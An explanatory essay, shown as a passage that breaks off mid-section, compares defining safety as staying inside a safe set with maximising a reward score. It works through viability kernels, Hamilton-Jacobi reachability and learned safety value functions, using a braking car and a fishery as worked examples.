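# Safety as Staying Inside a Safe Set Versus Maximising a Score

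## Two ways to say what safe behaviour is

Safety has two common definitions for machines that act on their own. Under the first, a machine is safe as long as it stays out of a set of forbidden situations, such as collisions. Under the second, every outcome has a score, higher for better outcomes, and the machine tries to make its total score as large as possible. Control engineers, who design autopilots and power grids, have mostly used the first definition, while researchers who build learning machines have mostly used the second.

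A single system can also use both definitions. *Human-AI Safety* (Bajcsy and Fisac, 2024), which applies ideas from control engineering to chatbots and other AI systems, divides what people want from a machine into values and needs. Values go into the quantity the machine maximises. Needs become hard constraints, and safety means that these constraints are met at every moment. A passenger's wish to arrive early would be a value, and the wish to arrive alive would be a need. One might reply that a need is only a value with a very large weight, and that a large enough penalty for death would have the same effect as a constraint. Much of the disagreement over the two definitions depends on whether that reply is right.

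### A car and a wall

A car is driving straight at a wall. It is *d* metres away, moving at *v* metres per second, and its brakes can slow it by at most 5 m/s². This problem is small enough to solve by hand but has most of the parts of a much larger one.

The *state* of a system is everything about it at one moment that bears on what can happen next. For the car that comes to two numbers, *d* and *v*. Speed has to be in there because two cars ten metres from the wall have very different prospects if one is crawling and the other is doing 30 m/s. An *action* is whatever the controller can choose at that moment, here an acceleration *a* anywhere between −5 m/s² (full braking) and the most the engine can give. The *dynamics* are the rule by which a state and an action lead to the next state. The distance shrinks at the rate *v* and the speed changes at the rate *a*, until the car has stopped:

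*d*′ = −*v*,  *v*′ = *a*,  with *a* ≥ −5 and *v* ≥ 0.

A real road has ice and other drivers, so the dynamics allow a range of next states instead of just one. A *policy* is a rule that picks an action in each state. Examples include "brake fully whenever the wall is closer than 50 metres", "never brake", and a neural network that turns camera images into pedal positions.

None of these terms separates good states from bad ones. The set-based definition does so with a *failure set*, the states the system must never enter. The car's instruction is "never touch the wall", so its failure set is every state with *d* < 0, where the bumper would be past the wall's face. A car that stops with its bumper exactly at the wall counts as having stopped in time, a convention that keeps the arithmetic simple. The *constraint set* is all the states outside the failure set.

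A system can be inside the constraint set now and still be certain to leave it. A car one metre from a wall and heading towards it at 30 m/s hasn't hit anything yet, but no driver can prevent the crash. The term *safe set* therefore has a stricter meaning, a set of states within which some policy can keep the system forever. The largest such set is called the viability kernel. Bajcsy and Fisac consider the gap between "no failure yet" and "failure still avoidable" to be the fundamental problem of safety-critical control. They give the example of a car approaching stopped traffic on a highway. Speeding up causes no immediate collision, but it can commit the car to hitting the queue a few moments later, however hard it brakes by then.

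The score-based definition puts good and bad into a *reward*, a number attached to each step. Suppose the car earns one point for every metre it advances and loses 1,000 points if it hits the wall. Its *score* is the expected sum of these rewards, where "expected" means averaged over whatever chance there is in the dynamics, and the best policy is the one with the highest score. Designers often add *discounting*, which makes later rewards count for less. They pick a factor γ between 0 and 1 and multiply the reward that lies *t* steps ahead by γ to the power *t*:

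score = E[ *r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + … ]

Discounting with a γ below 1 keeps the sum finite when a task has no end, as long as the rewards are bounded. It also reduces the penalty for a distant crash. With γ at 0.9 per second, a crash ten seconds away lowers the score by about 349 points instead of 1,000.

Both forms express the wish that the car should not crash. The set-based form rules out a crash no matter how much progress it would allow, while the score-based form treats a crash as equal to losing 1,000 metres of progress. Leaving discounting aside, a one-in-a-thousand chance of a crash therefore lowers the expected score by one point, the same as losing one metre. A designer who finds that trade-off absurd can raise the penalty to a million, but still has to choose a number.

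Neither form can be used in a real car as it stands, because the car has no direct access to *d*. It has a radar reading, or perhaps a classifier trained to sort camera images into "too close" and "fine". A measurable stand-in like this for what the designer wants is a *proxy*. A proxy can be a score, such as points for metres on the odometer, or a boundary, such as the line a classifier draws between its two kinds of image. Bajcsy and Fisac use one symbol for the true failure set, the states in which somebody's critical need really goes unmet, and another for the failure set as the AI system infers it. The two sets are close for a driver-assistance system, because sensors can detect a collision, but they may not be for a chatbot, because a remark can badly hurt a user who gives no sign of it.

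### Survival as a region

The set-based view has one of its roots in biology. In *Design for a Brain* (1952), the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby, an early figure in cybernetics (the study of regulation in animals and machines), looked for an objective definition of survival. He observed that cutting a man's hair from four inches to one is a trivial change, but that if his systolic blood pressure drops from 120 millimetres of mercury to 30, he will soon be dead. Ashby called quantities like blood pressure, which are closely tied to survival and to one another, *essential variables*. He defined survival as behaviour that takes none of them outside given limits. On this definition, a blood pressure of 115 is neither better nor worse than one of 120, because both are within the limits.

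Ashby also explained how to identify the essential variables. The experimenter starts members of a species from many different conditions and observes what happens. Some large disturbances fade, while others grow until the animal has become something very different. The procedure is objective, but it uses up animals, so it is more practical for a biologist with many rats than for an engineer with only one reactor.

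Four years later, in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), he put the idea in a form close to the modern one. His example is a mouse trying to escape a cat. The mouse's possible states are M₁ to Mₙ, including one in which it is in four pieces, and the first *k* are those in which it counts as living. The cat's attack is an operation C that turns one state into another. The mouse survives an attack if C leaves it in one of the states M₁ to M_k. If the mouse is skilled enough to survive every attack, C always turns a living state into a living state. Those *k* states are then a safe set in the strict sense, because no number of attacks will take the mouse out of them. Ashby treated two other systems in the same way: a water bath that a thermostat keeps between 36° and 37°C, and an automatic pilot, which has to keep yaw, pitch and roll within limits.

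The full mathematics came from France. By the account of Aubin, Bayen and Saint-Pierre (2011), in *Viability Theory*, the theory of that name started in 1976 as an attempt to translate the title of a book by the biologist Jacques Monod, *Chance and Necessity*, into symbols:

*x*′(*t*) ∈ *F*(*x*(*t*))  and  *x*(*t*) ∈ *K*.

The left-hand part is chance. From a state *x*, the system may move in any direction in the set *F*(*x*), just as the car's motion depends on the pedals. The right-hand part is necessity, the requirement that the state lie in the constraint set *K* at every time *t*. Aubin and colleagues connect this requirement with the work of two physiologists, Claude Bernard on the constancy of the body's internal environment and Walter Cannon on homeostasis. Ashby had also drawn on Cannon.

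Viability theory also reverses the usual order of modelling, which is to pick a starting state and study what follows from it. The modeller first fixes a desired property, then searches for the starting states from which at least one course of events, or every course, has that property. "At least one" applies when someone can steer the system, as a driver steers a car, and "every" applies when no one can.

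Viability theory arose partly from dissatisfaction with maximising. Aubin and Cellina (1982), in *Differential Inclusions and Viability Theory*, objected that choosing the best course by some criterion presupposes a decision maker who controls the system, knows the future perfectly, and settles the whole course at the outset. Evolving species have no such decision maker and only have to stay within the constraints that keep them alive. This is a fair objection to the optimal control of the time, but a weaker one to later learning systems, whose policies respond to each state as it arises and whose estimates of the future come from experience. Even so, someone still has to specify a criterion for these systems that covers the whole future.

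According to Bajcsy and Fisac, engineers working on aircraft, robots and cars deliberately plan for the worst case, using the theory of zero-sum dynamic games from the 1950s. They model the other pilot or the pedestrian as an adversary who makes the worst move available, and they require the controller to stay out of the failure set even then. Because an adversary with enough freedom can defeat any controller, they also specify an *operational design domain*, the conditions under which the guarantee holds. For aircraft collision avoidance, these include limits on each aircraft's thrust and angle of attack. Without a good model of the people involved, it is prudent to assume very little about them, but the resulting machine is often too timid in ordinary encounters.

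### From wagers to rewards

The score-based view grew out of the study of gambling. In 1738 Daniel Bernoulli pointed out that a rich man can sensibly pay 9,000 ducats for a ticket with an even chance of 20,000 ducats or nothing, while a pauper cannot. The ducats are the same for both men, so the prize's worth, or *utility*, must be different from its size in money. Bernoulli's rule for choosing between gambles is to weight the utility of each possible outcome by its probability, add up the results, and choose the act with the highest sum. According to the HET Website, a reference site on the history of economic thought, economists made little use of this rule until John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern took it up in 1944 in their *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*.

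*Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. Staying dry but encumbered is worth 5, getting wet 0, and walking dry with free hands 10. Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5, and leaving it has 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it. If the three utilities are instead 4, 2 and 8, taking the umbrella comes to 4 and leaving it to 4.4, so the walker should leave it, even though the ranking of the three outcomes is the same. The right choice therefore depends on the size of the gaps between the utilities as well as their order, and the penalty of 1,000 points for hitting the wall sets one such gap.

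Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward, applies this outlook to decisions made over time. Its standard model, the Markov decision process, dates from Richard Bellman's work in 1957. It consists of states, actions, a reward, and dynamics in which the next state depends only on the present state and action. The model reflects a broader belief that Richard Sutton, one of the field's founders, called the reward hypothesis. It holds that everything people mean by goals and purposes can be well thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single number the agent receives. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that the field should relax three implicit assumptions, including this one.

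If the hypothesis held without exception, "never touch the wall" would be one more goal to express as a reward, and the set-based view would be a special case of the other. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out what it takes. They start from preferences between histories, meaning sequences of observations and actions, and between gambles over histories. They prove that a reward and a discount factor can represent such preferences exactly when the preferences satisfy the four axioms behind von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem and a fifth, about how a preference between two histories changes when the same step comes before both. The value of a history then has a simple form, the reward for its first step plus the discounted value of the rest:

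*u*(*t* · *h*) = *r*(*t*) + γ(*t*) *u*(*h*),

where *t* is the first step and *h* is what comes after it. So the hypothesis is true of some goals and false of others, and whether it is true of a safety requirement has to be checked.

### When a measure becomes a target

A proxy tends to become less reliable when people optimise for it. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, remarked that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once officials use it for control. FORRT's *Goodhart’s Law*, a glossary entry for researchers, quotes the usual wording of the law, which Marilyn Strathern wrote in 1997: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". For example, English league tables compared schools by how many pupils passed their GCSE examinations at grade C or better, and schools responded by concentrating on pupils at the border between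 C and D. Better teaching for a pupil already safely on course for a B would not raise the count. The count had been a reasonable sign of good teaching while nobody was working to raise it. *Goodharting*, which has several variants, means optimising a proxy until it stops tracking what it stood for.

Schools have limited time and some scruples, but an artificial agent may try millions of policies and settle on whichever scores best on the proxy. The better it is at searching, the more likely it is to find the places where the proxy is wrong. Such places exist when a reward function rewards slightly the wrong thing, or when a learned boundary puts a few dangerous states on the safe side. Which of the two framings better withstands a capable optimiser? They also differ in what the designer must know in advance. Defining a safe set requires knowing the failure set and the dynamics, while defining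 a score requires knowing how many metres a crash is worth.

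## Viability kernels: the states from which failure can still be avoided

Once a designer has fixed the failure set and the dynamics, calculation alone settles which states belong to the largest safe set. With *K* again standing for the constraint set, the viability kernel, as Jean-Pierre Aubin defined it, is

Viab(*K*) = { *x*₀ in *K* : under at least one choice of actions, *x*(*t*) stays in *K* for all *t* ≥ 0 }.

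Changing "at least one" to "every" gives a smaller set, which Aubin and colleagues call the invariance kernel:

Inv(*K*) = { *x*₀ in *K* : under every choice of actions, *x*(*t*) stays in *K* for all *t* ≥ 0 }.

Under full braking, the car from the previous section loses 5 m/s of speed every second, so from speed *v* it stops after *v*/5 seconds. Its average speed while braking is *v*/2, so it travels *v*²/10 metres, and no other policy stops it in a shorter distance. A state is therefore in the viability kernel exactly when *d* ≥ *v*²/10. At 20 m/s the car needs 40 metres to stop. If it is only 30 metres from the wall at that speed, it has not crashed yet, but even with full braking it will hit the wall two seconds later at 10 m/s.

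The car's invariance kernel is empty, because from any state a driver can accelerate into the wall. If the engine fails and the driver can only coast or brake, the invariance kernel contains only the states in which the car is already stationary. Invariance matters when a guarantee has to hold for every possible driver. Most real systems need a mixture of the two kernels. The driver controls the pedals but not the weather, so a useful kernel contains the states from which some policy keeps the car from hitting the wall in all the weather the designer allows for. If ice can halve the braking deceleration, the condition becomes *d* ≥ *v*²/5, and a car travelling at 20 m/s must be at least 80 metres from the wall.

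The states outside the viability kernel make up the backward reachable tube. For the car on a dry road, the tube contains every state with *d* < *v*²/10, including those already past the wall. Roboticists who care only about collisions call the states in the tube inevitable collision states, as Bouguerra, Fraichard and Fezari explain in *Viability-Based Guaranteed Safe Robot Navigation* (2019). The vocabulary can mislead, because Heim's thesis on walking robots, *Viability in State-Action Space* (2019), uses "backreachable set" for the states from which a robot can reach its target.

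### Why a doomed state stays doomed

A system that leaves the kernel cannot get back in without failing first. If it could, the actions that brought it back, followed by the policy that keeps it safe inside, would avoid failure forever, so the outside state it returned from would have been in the kernel by definition. The system must also fail in finite time, because if it never failed, the state it was in would have been viable.

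This argument assumes that each action has a definite result. When results depend partly on chance, *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) defines the kernel as the states from which a policy can avoid failure with probability one. A system outside that kernel may still avoid failure by luck, but no policy can guarantee that it will.

A controller has a lot of freedom away from the edge of the kernel. Aubin (1982), in *A Nontechnical Presentation of Viability Theory*, observed that a system in the interior can keep its current control and has to change it only if it reaches the boundary while heading outwards. A car doing 20 m/s at exactly 40 metres has one viable action left, full braking. At 60 metres, the driver can coast for another second before braking, but a driver who takes a second to find the brake needs the full 60 metres.

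### Removing doomed states one pass at a time

Few systems have a stopping distance that can be worked out by hand. The standard general method, which Patrick Saint-Pierre published in 1994, replaces the continuous range of states with a finite grid and deletes states from it. It starts with *K*₀, all the grid states in the constraint set. Each pass keeps only the states from which some action leads to a state that survived the previous pass:

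*K*ₙ₊₁ = { *s* in *K*ₙ : some action takes *s* to a state in *K*ₙ }.

The first pass removes states from which every action leads into the failure set in one step. Each later pass removes states from which every action leads to the failure set or to a state already removed. Because the grid is finite, a pass eventually removes nothing. Every remaining state then has an action that leads to a remaining state, so the controller can stay among them forever.

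Suppose the car's driver makes one decision a second and its top speed is 20 m/s. In a second of full braking it slows by 5 m/s and covers *v* − 2.5 metres. Full braking is the only action worth checking, since any other leaves the car closer to the wall and faster. The smallest distance that survives each pass is then:

| Pass | 5 m/s | 10 m/s | 15 m/s | 20 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 m | 7.5 m | 12.5 m | 17.5 m |
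| 2 | 2.5 m | 10 m | 20 m | 30 m |
| 3 | 2.5 m | 10 m | 22.5 m | 37.5 m |
| 4 | 2.5 m | 10 m | 22.5 m | 40 m |

A fifth pass changes nothing, and the last row matches *v*²/10. The car at 30 metres and 20 m/s stays in the set for two passes and is removed in the third, because even with full braking it reaches the wall after two seconds and would be past it after three.

An engineer who stops after two passes would therefore count that car as safe. The unfinished calculation always errs in this direction, since each pass can only remove states. *Viability Kernel for Ecosystem Management Models* (2009) points out that the kernel can also be bounded from inside, because it contains any set within which some policy can keep the system. On the dry road, the states with *d* ≥ *v*²/5 form such a set, because braking at half strength is enough from there. An engineer who can prove this has a guarantee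 without knowing the whole kernel, but relying on the smaller set means forbidding some states that are in fact safe.

The grid can also cause errors. In the car example, each step from a grid state happens to end exactly on another one. In general a step ends between grid states, so Saint-Pierre's method keeps a state if its successor is close enough to a state that is also kept. Bouguerra and colleagues show how this can keep states from which failure is unavoidable. A series of approximate steps can look like a safe path although no real robot could follow it, and a path can leave the constraint set between two grid states that are both inside. The errors vanish as the grid becomes infinitely fine, but a computer can only use a finite grid. Bouguerra and colleagues therefore build the grid from the robot's possible movements, so that every step ends on a grid state, and check the path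 between grid states.

*A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems* (Tabbara, Badr and Sibai, 2025) treats each grid cell as a block and calculates the best and worst possible outcomes from anywhere inside it. This shows that some cells are certainly safe and some are certain to fail, and the method splits the undecided ones into smaller cells and repeats the calculation. Treating any cells still undecided as certain to fail gives a cautious estimate of the safe set at any resolution.

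### The cost of a grid

With *n* values for each of *d* state variables, a grid has *n*ᵈ states. Richard Bellman called this exponential growth the curse of dimensionality, as *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) recounts. At 100 values each for distance and speed, the car has 10,000 grid states. Adding a second car's distance and speed raises this to 100 million. A drone has twelve state variables (position, velocity, orientation and rate of rotation, each in three directions). Even at a coarse ten values per variable, that makes a trillion states, and storing one eight-byte number for each takes eight terabytes. Each pass then has to try the available actions in each state.

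In practice, the calculation can run out of memory with only five variables. On a laptop with 18 gigabytes of memory, Tabbara and colleagues classified between 88 and 98 per cent of the state space for three systems with two, three and four variables. For their fifth system, a simple bicycle model with five variables, memory ran out in the ninth round of splitting, with 11.5 per cent classified. The calculation can at least be done in advance. Bouguerra and colleagues needed 6 to 20 minutes for each scenario, and afterwards the robot only had to look up which actions were viable in its current state.

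According to *Extending and Unifying the Fundamental Tasks of Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2026), the curse of dimensionality still makes high-dimensional problems hard to compute, and researchers increasingly use neural networks to approximate the answer. They can do this because a function of the state can encode the kernel, as Coquelin, Martin and Munos showed in *A Dynamic Programming Approach to Viability Problems* (2007). But Tabbara and colleagues note that such approximations generally have no guarantee of correctness.

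### A fishery with a floor and a minimum catch

Viability theory has many applications in fisheries, where the edge of the kernel is harder to guess than a braking distance. Let *x* be the stock of fish in tonnes, and suppose that without fishing it grows by 0.4*x*(1 − *x*/1000) tonnes a year. A small stock grows by nearly 40 per cent a year, while a stock of 1,000 tonnes has filled its waters and doesn't grow at all. With a catch of *h* tonnes a year,

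*x*′ = 0.4*x*(1 − *x*/1000) − *h*.

The regulator wants the fish stock to stay at or above 150 tonnes, and the boats need to land at least 60 tonnes a year to stay in business. Eisenack, Scheffran and Kropp impose the same two kinds of constraint in *Viability Analysis of Management Frameworks for Fisheries*.

At the lower edge of the kernel, growth just covers the minimum catch. Setting 0.4*x*(1 − *x*/1000) equal to 60 gives *x* = 500 ± √100,000, and the smaller solution is about 184 tonnes. A stock of 170 tonnes is still above the floor, and the boats can still land their 60 tonnes, but the fish add only about 56 tonnes a year. The stock shrinks, which slows its growth further, and after nearly three and a half years it drops below the floor.

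The floor has no effect on where the kernel begins. Lowering it from 150 to 100 tonnes would postpone the failure but make no more states viable. Lowering the minimum catch to 51 tonnes, which equals the stock's growth at 150 tonnes, would make every state above the floor viable. Eisenack and colleagues prove more generally that the whole range above the floor can be viable only if growth at the floor covers the minimum catch.

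Now suppose the regulator works with a score instead, the average yearly catch. Growth is fastest at 500 tonnes, where it reaches 100 tonnes a year, so the largest catch the stock can sustain is 100. If the regulator fixes the catch at that figure, the equation becomes

*x*′ = −0.0004(*x* − 500)².

The right-hand side is negative on both sides of 500, so a larger stock declines towards 500 and settles there, but a stock even slightly below 500 keeps declining. The decline is slow at first. A stock of 490 tonnes loses 40 kilograms in the first year, which no survey would detect, and takes more than two centuries to reach the floor. A stock of 450 tonnes takes 43 years, and a stock of 400 takes 18. If scientists overestimate the peak growth by 5 per cent and the boats take 105 tonnes a year, even a stock of 500 reaches the floor in 28 years.

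Fixing the catch in advance causes much of this trouble, and the score doesn't require it. A regulator can pursue the same score with a rule that adjusts the catch to the stock. If the boats take a fifth of the stock each year, they still land 100 tonnes when the stock is 500, but they take less when the stock drops, and it recovers from any level above zero. However, this rule lets the catch fall below 60 tonnes whenever the stock is under 300. Taking a fifth of the stock or 60 tonnes, whichever is more, meets both constraints from 184 tonnes upwards and still ends at 100 tonnes a year.

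The most cautious viable policy, landing 60 tonnes every year, gives up 40 per cent of the sustainable catch. Eisenack and colleagues find the same weakness in their cautious strategy, which keeps the fishery viable but holds profits to a minimum. A less cautious policy with a larger catch can also keep the fishery in the kernel, but the definition of the kernel gives no reason to prefer it.

Maximising a score that discounts the future can still mean destroying the stock. *A Viability Analysis for a Bio-Economic Model* (Béné, Doyen and Gabay, 2000) cites a 1973 result by the mathematician Colin Clark that when a stock grows more slowly than the discount rate, it can be optimal to catch everything and invest the money elsewhere. The fish stock in this example grows too fast for that to be likely, but for a species that adds 3 per cent a year, an ordinary interest rate would be high enough.

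These calculations assume that the regulator can change the catch overnight. In the model of Béné and colleagues, the fleet can shrink only at a limited rate, so fishing effort, much like the speed of the car, takes time to bring down. The edge of the kernel then consists of the states at which the fleet must immediately start shrinking as fast as it can to avoid a later loss. When fishing effort is high, the fishery reaches this edge while it is still profitable.

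The dynamics also have to include how people respond to the rules. Eisenack and colleagues model a council in which scientists recommend a catch and fishing firms bargain for more. If the scientists recommend a catch equal to the stock's growth, and this is low enough to restrain the firms, the agreed catch exceeds the growth and the stock falls, even when the scientists measure the growth perfectly.

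### When the constraints cannot all hold

At 170 tonnes, the regulator is certain to break a constraint but can still choose which one. Closing the fishery for about three months would bring the stock back to 184 tonnes, but the catch would fall below the required minimum. The driver 30 metres from the wall has no such choice. "Inevitable failure" can therefore mean a crash or three months of missed catch, depending on what the designer put in the failure set. The proof that no system returns to the kernel without failing on the way still holds, because the fishery breaks the minimum-catch constraint as it recovers.

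To distinguish states from which a fishery can recover from those where it cannot, Béné and colleagues calculate the shortest total time that the fishery must spend making a loss. This time is zero inside the kernel, finite where the fishery can recover, and infinite where the stock will collapse whatever the regulator does. *Defining viable recovery paths toward sustainable fisheries* (Martinet, Thebaud and Doyen, 2007) applies a similar measure to the Norway lobster fishery in the Bay of Biscay, counting the periods in which a path back to viability breaks the constraints.

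The kernel can also be empty. If the boats in the example needed 105 tonnes a year, no stock could support them, and the algorithm would delete every state. An empty kernel proves that the requirements contradict each other, which is useful to know before fishing begins. *Viable harvest of monotone bioeconomic models* (2009) derives upper limits on the catch from a species' biology alone, without data on the current stock. Recorded data for Chilean sea bass exceeded these limits, while those for alfonsino, a deep-sea fish, stayed within them. Aubin suggested enlarging the constraint set when no change of control can save a system, which for the sea bass means accepting a smaller catch.

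If nobody can relax the requirements, an empty kernel gives no guidance. Failure is unavoidable from every state, but it takes longer from some than from others. With a catch of 105 tonnes, a stock of 1,000 lasts about 58 years before it reaches the floor, and a stock of 500 lasts 28. *The method of characteristics revisited* proves that when a closed and bounded constraint set has an empty kernel, there is a longest time that any state can last, and it calls the states that last that long the viability core. Choosing a state by how long it will last means ranking states by a number, so here the set-based approach relies on a score.

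Requiring a system to stay safe forever can be enough to leave the viability kernel empty. Bouguerra and colleagues tried to include moving obstacles by adding time as a state variable. A finite grid has to end at some last moment, and every robot eventually runs past it, so the algorithm deletes every state. They avoided this in two special cases, when the obstacles eventually stop moving and when the obstacles repeat the same motion forever, like a revolving door. They had no solution for obstacles that move in arbitrary ways, such as pedestrians.

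### When doing nothing leaves the kernel

A car doing 20 m/s, 40 metres from the wall, is viable, but if the driver lets it coast, it leaves the kernel at once. *From lakes and glades to viability algorithms* (2017) uses the term *shelter* for the region where a system stays safe without any effort, and compares it to a nest in which ducklings don't have to swim. The car's shelter is the set of states in which it is stationary in front of the wall.

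Some systems have a viability kernel but no safe state in which they can stop. Bouguerra and colleagues simulated a robot that, like an aeroplane, must stay above a minimum speed, in corridors too narrow for it to circle. Flying straight on would take it into a wall. Its kernel is not empty, however, and by choosing only viable actions the robot kept flying around the corridors without a collision. Walking robots have a similar problem. Heim notes that most of the legged machines that interest him are unstable without feedback control, so one that stops responding mid-stride will probably fall.

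In other situations, standing still is the right choice. Another of the simulated robots had to cross an area patrolled by sentinels that could detect only moving objects, so it could stay in full view as long as it didn't move. A designer therefore cannot assume that inaction is safe, because that depends on the state and the dynamics. The designer also has to define inaction. In the fishery, it could mean catching nothing, which immediately breaks the minimum catch, or keeping last year's catch. Keeping the catch at 60 tonnes a year is safe for any stock above 184, but keeping it at 100 tonnes is safe only for a stock of 500 or more.

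## Reachability analysis and control barrier functions

A car travelling at 20 m/s is in the viability kernel whether it is 41 or 400 metres from the wall, but at 41 metres it has to brake almost immediately. Two methods from control engineering replace this yes-or-no answer with a number, which is negative when the state is unsafe and is larger the more room the car has to stop. Reachability analysis calculates the number from the car's dynamics. With a control barrier function, the designer proposes a formula for the number and then has to prove that the formula is valid.

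### The closest the car will come to the wall

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability analysis starts from a margin *g*(*s*), which is negative for states in the failure set and zero or positive for all others. The usual choice is the signed distance to failure, which for the car is just *d*. The *safety value function* is the smallest margin the system will ever have if it tries its hardest to avoid failure:

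*V*(*s*) = max over policies of [ min over *t* ≥ 0 of *g*(*s*ₜ) ],

where *s*ₜ is the state *t* seconds later. The car does best by braking fully, which uses up *v*²/10 metres and leaves it stationary, so *V* = *d* − *v*²/10. At 50 metres and 20 m/s, *V* is 10, because the car can stop ten metres short of the wall. At 30 metres it is −10, because with no wall in the way the car would stop ten metres past where its face had been. The viability kernel is the set of states where *V* is at least 0, and the backward reachable tube is the set where it is negative.

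A score adds up what happens at different times, but *V* takes the minimum, so an hour spent 100 metres from the wall cannot make up for one moment past it. Measuring the margin in feet instead of metres would change the values of *V* but not the kernel.

Trying every policy over an unlimited future is impossible, but the calculation can go one step at a time. The smallest margin occurs either now or later, so

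*V*(*s*) = min{ *g*(*s*), max over *a* of *V*(*f*(*s*, *a*)) },

where *f*(*s*, *a*) is the state that follows when the controller takes action *a* in state *s*. This is the safety version of the Bellman equation, the standard tool for breaking a long decision problem into single steps. Suppose again that the driver makes one decision a second. From 50 metres and 20 m/s, full braking leads to 32.5 metres and 15 m/s, where *V* is 10. Coasting leads to 30 metres and 20 m/s, where *V* is −10. Braking at half strength leads to a state where *V* is only 0.6. The largest of these is 10, which is less than the present margin of 50, so *V* is 10.

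To solve the equation, a computer can start with *V* = *g* and apply the right-hand side repeatedly. For the car at 30 metres and 20 m/s, the estimate starts at 30 and becomes 12.5, 0, −7.5 and finally −10. It turns negative on the third pass, when Saint-Pierre's method also deletes this state from the grid. The two methods remove the same states, but this one also gives the size of the shortfall. In continuous time, the Bellman equation becomes a Hamilton–Jacobi partial differential equation.

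The solution also supplies a policy, which is to take the action that leads to the highest *V*. For the car, that means braking fully until it stops and then staying put. This is a good fallback policy for a safety filter, but it can't be used for ordinary driving because it wouldn't take the car to its destination.

### When the road plays against the driver

So far each action has had one definite result. To allow for ice, gusts of wind or errors in the model, engineers add a disturbance *w*, which can take any value within stated limits, and assume that it always takes the worst one:

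*V*(*s*) = min{ *g*(*s*), max over *a* of min over *w* of *V*(*f*(*s*, *a*, *w*)) }.

This is a zero-sum game, in which whatever one player gains the other loses. Game theorists call the equation the Isaacs equation. On the icy road, the worst case is ice all the way, so *V* becomes *d* − *v*²/5, and a car at 50 metres and 20 m/s has a value of −30 instead of 10.

The order of "max" and "min" matters because it determines whether the controller or the disturbance moves first. Suppose a car can swerve left or right around a pedestrian, who can also step left or right. The car can go the other way if the pedestrian commits first, but no swerve is certain to work if the pedestrian moves second. In the equation, the disturbance has the advantage of moving second, as *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) points out. In continuous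 time, *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the disturbance "non-anticipative" strategies, which can respond to what the controller has done so far but not to what it will do later.

A guarantee of this kind covers every disturbance within the limits but none outside them, so it does not promise "absolute safety", as Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023) point out in *The Safety Filter*. The alternative is a chance constraint, which keeps the probability of failure below a stated level. Hsu and colleagues consider this suitable for a robot vacuum cleaner but are more doubtful about it for a self-driving car, because the rare failures it allows may kill people.

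### Learning the value function

Tabulating *V* on a grid takes as much computation as tabulating the kernel, so it is infeasible for the same systems. Reinforcement learning can handle many more variables, because it trains a neural network on sampled experience instead of filling in a table. But the safety Bellman equation has false solutions, which make it unsuitable for this as it stands. Suppose the car's top speed is 20 m/s, so it can never end up more than 40 metres past the wall. A function equal to −100 in every state then satisfies the equation, since −100 is always less than the present margin. A calculation that starts from *V* = *g* avoids this false solution, but a neural network starts from an arbitrary guess and could settle on it.

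Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging hamilton-jacobi safety analysis and reinforcement learning*, dealt with this by adding a discount factor γ:

*V*(*s*) = (1 − γ) *g*(*s*) + γ min{ *g*(*s*), max over *a* of *V*(*f*(*s*, *a*)) }.

γ can be read as the probability that the episode continues for another step. If two guesses at *V* differ by at most one metre in any state, after one pass through the new equation they differ by at most γ metres. Repeated passes therefore make all guesses converge to the same solution. Fisac and colleagues checked the learned values against exact ones on small problems and then learned safe sets for simulated systems with up to 18 state variables.

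The discount also moves the edge of the safe set. With one-second steps and γ at 0.9, the discounted value for a car at 20 m/s reaches zero at 33 metres instead of 40. A car at 35 metres would count as safe although it is certain to crash. With γ at 0.99, the edge is at 39.3 metres. The error always makes the safe set too large, because discounting gives less weight to a distant crash, as it does in a score.

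Engineers therefore usually raise γ towards 1 during training. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *λ-Reachability*, object that one setting then controls both accuracy and stability, since a γ near 1 gives accurate values but makes training less stable. Their method looks ahead a random number of steps, takes the worst margin along the way, and only sometimes includes the network's estimate of what comes afterwards. Separate settings then control accuracy and stability. On a humanoid robot with 37 degrees of freedom, the method located the edge of the safe set better than one-step methods did. However, it measures the safety of one given walking policy, so a better policy might avoid failure from a state that the method marks as unsafe. The "safe" labels used to evaluate it also depend on the assumption that a robot still upright at the end of an episode would have stayed upright forever.

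*Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues, 2026) keeps the edge of the safe set exactly where it was. It multiplies the margin at time *t* by e^(−λ*t*), which shrinks the margin but cannot change its sign, so the car at 35 metres still gets a negative value. The paper proves that the resulting equation has a single solution and that repeated passes converge to it. When the horizon is unlimited, however, the same factor shrinks every positive margin towards zero, so all safe states get the value 0 and the value no longer shows how much room is left.

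Learning can also handle failures that nobody can write down as a distance. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, had a robot arm pick up an open bag of sweets without spilling them. One network learned from camera images to predict the results of the arm's movements, another learned to recognise failures, and the value function was trained on their predictions. The safety controller reduced failures by 63.6 per cent compared with a policy trained by imitation. But Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that even a perfect solution would only give an assurance relative to the data used to train the two networks. Learning the value function also takes many samples, which is a difficulty when a system has to stay safe while it learns, according to *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024).

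### A limit on how fast the margin may shrink

A *control barrier function* *h* is non-negative exactly on a safe set and comes with a limit on how fast it may fall. In every state of the set, at least one available action must satisfy

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −α*h*,

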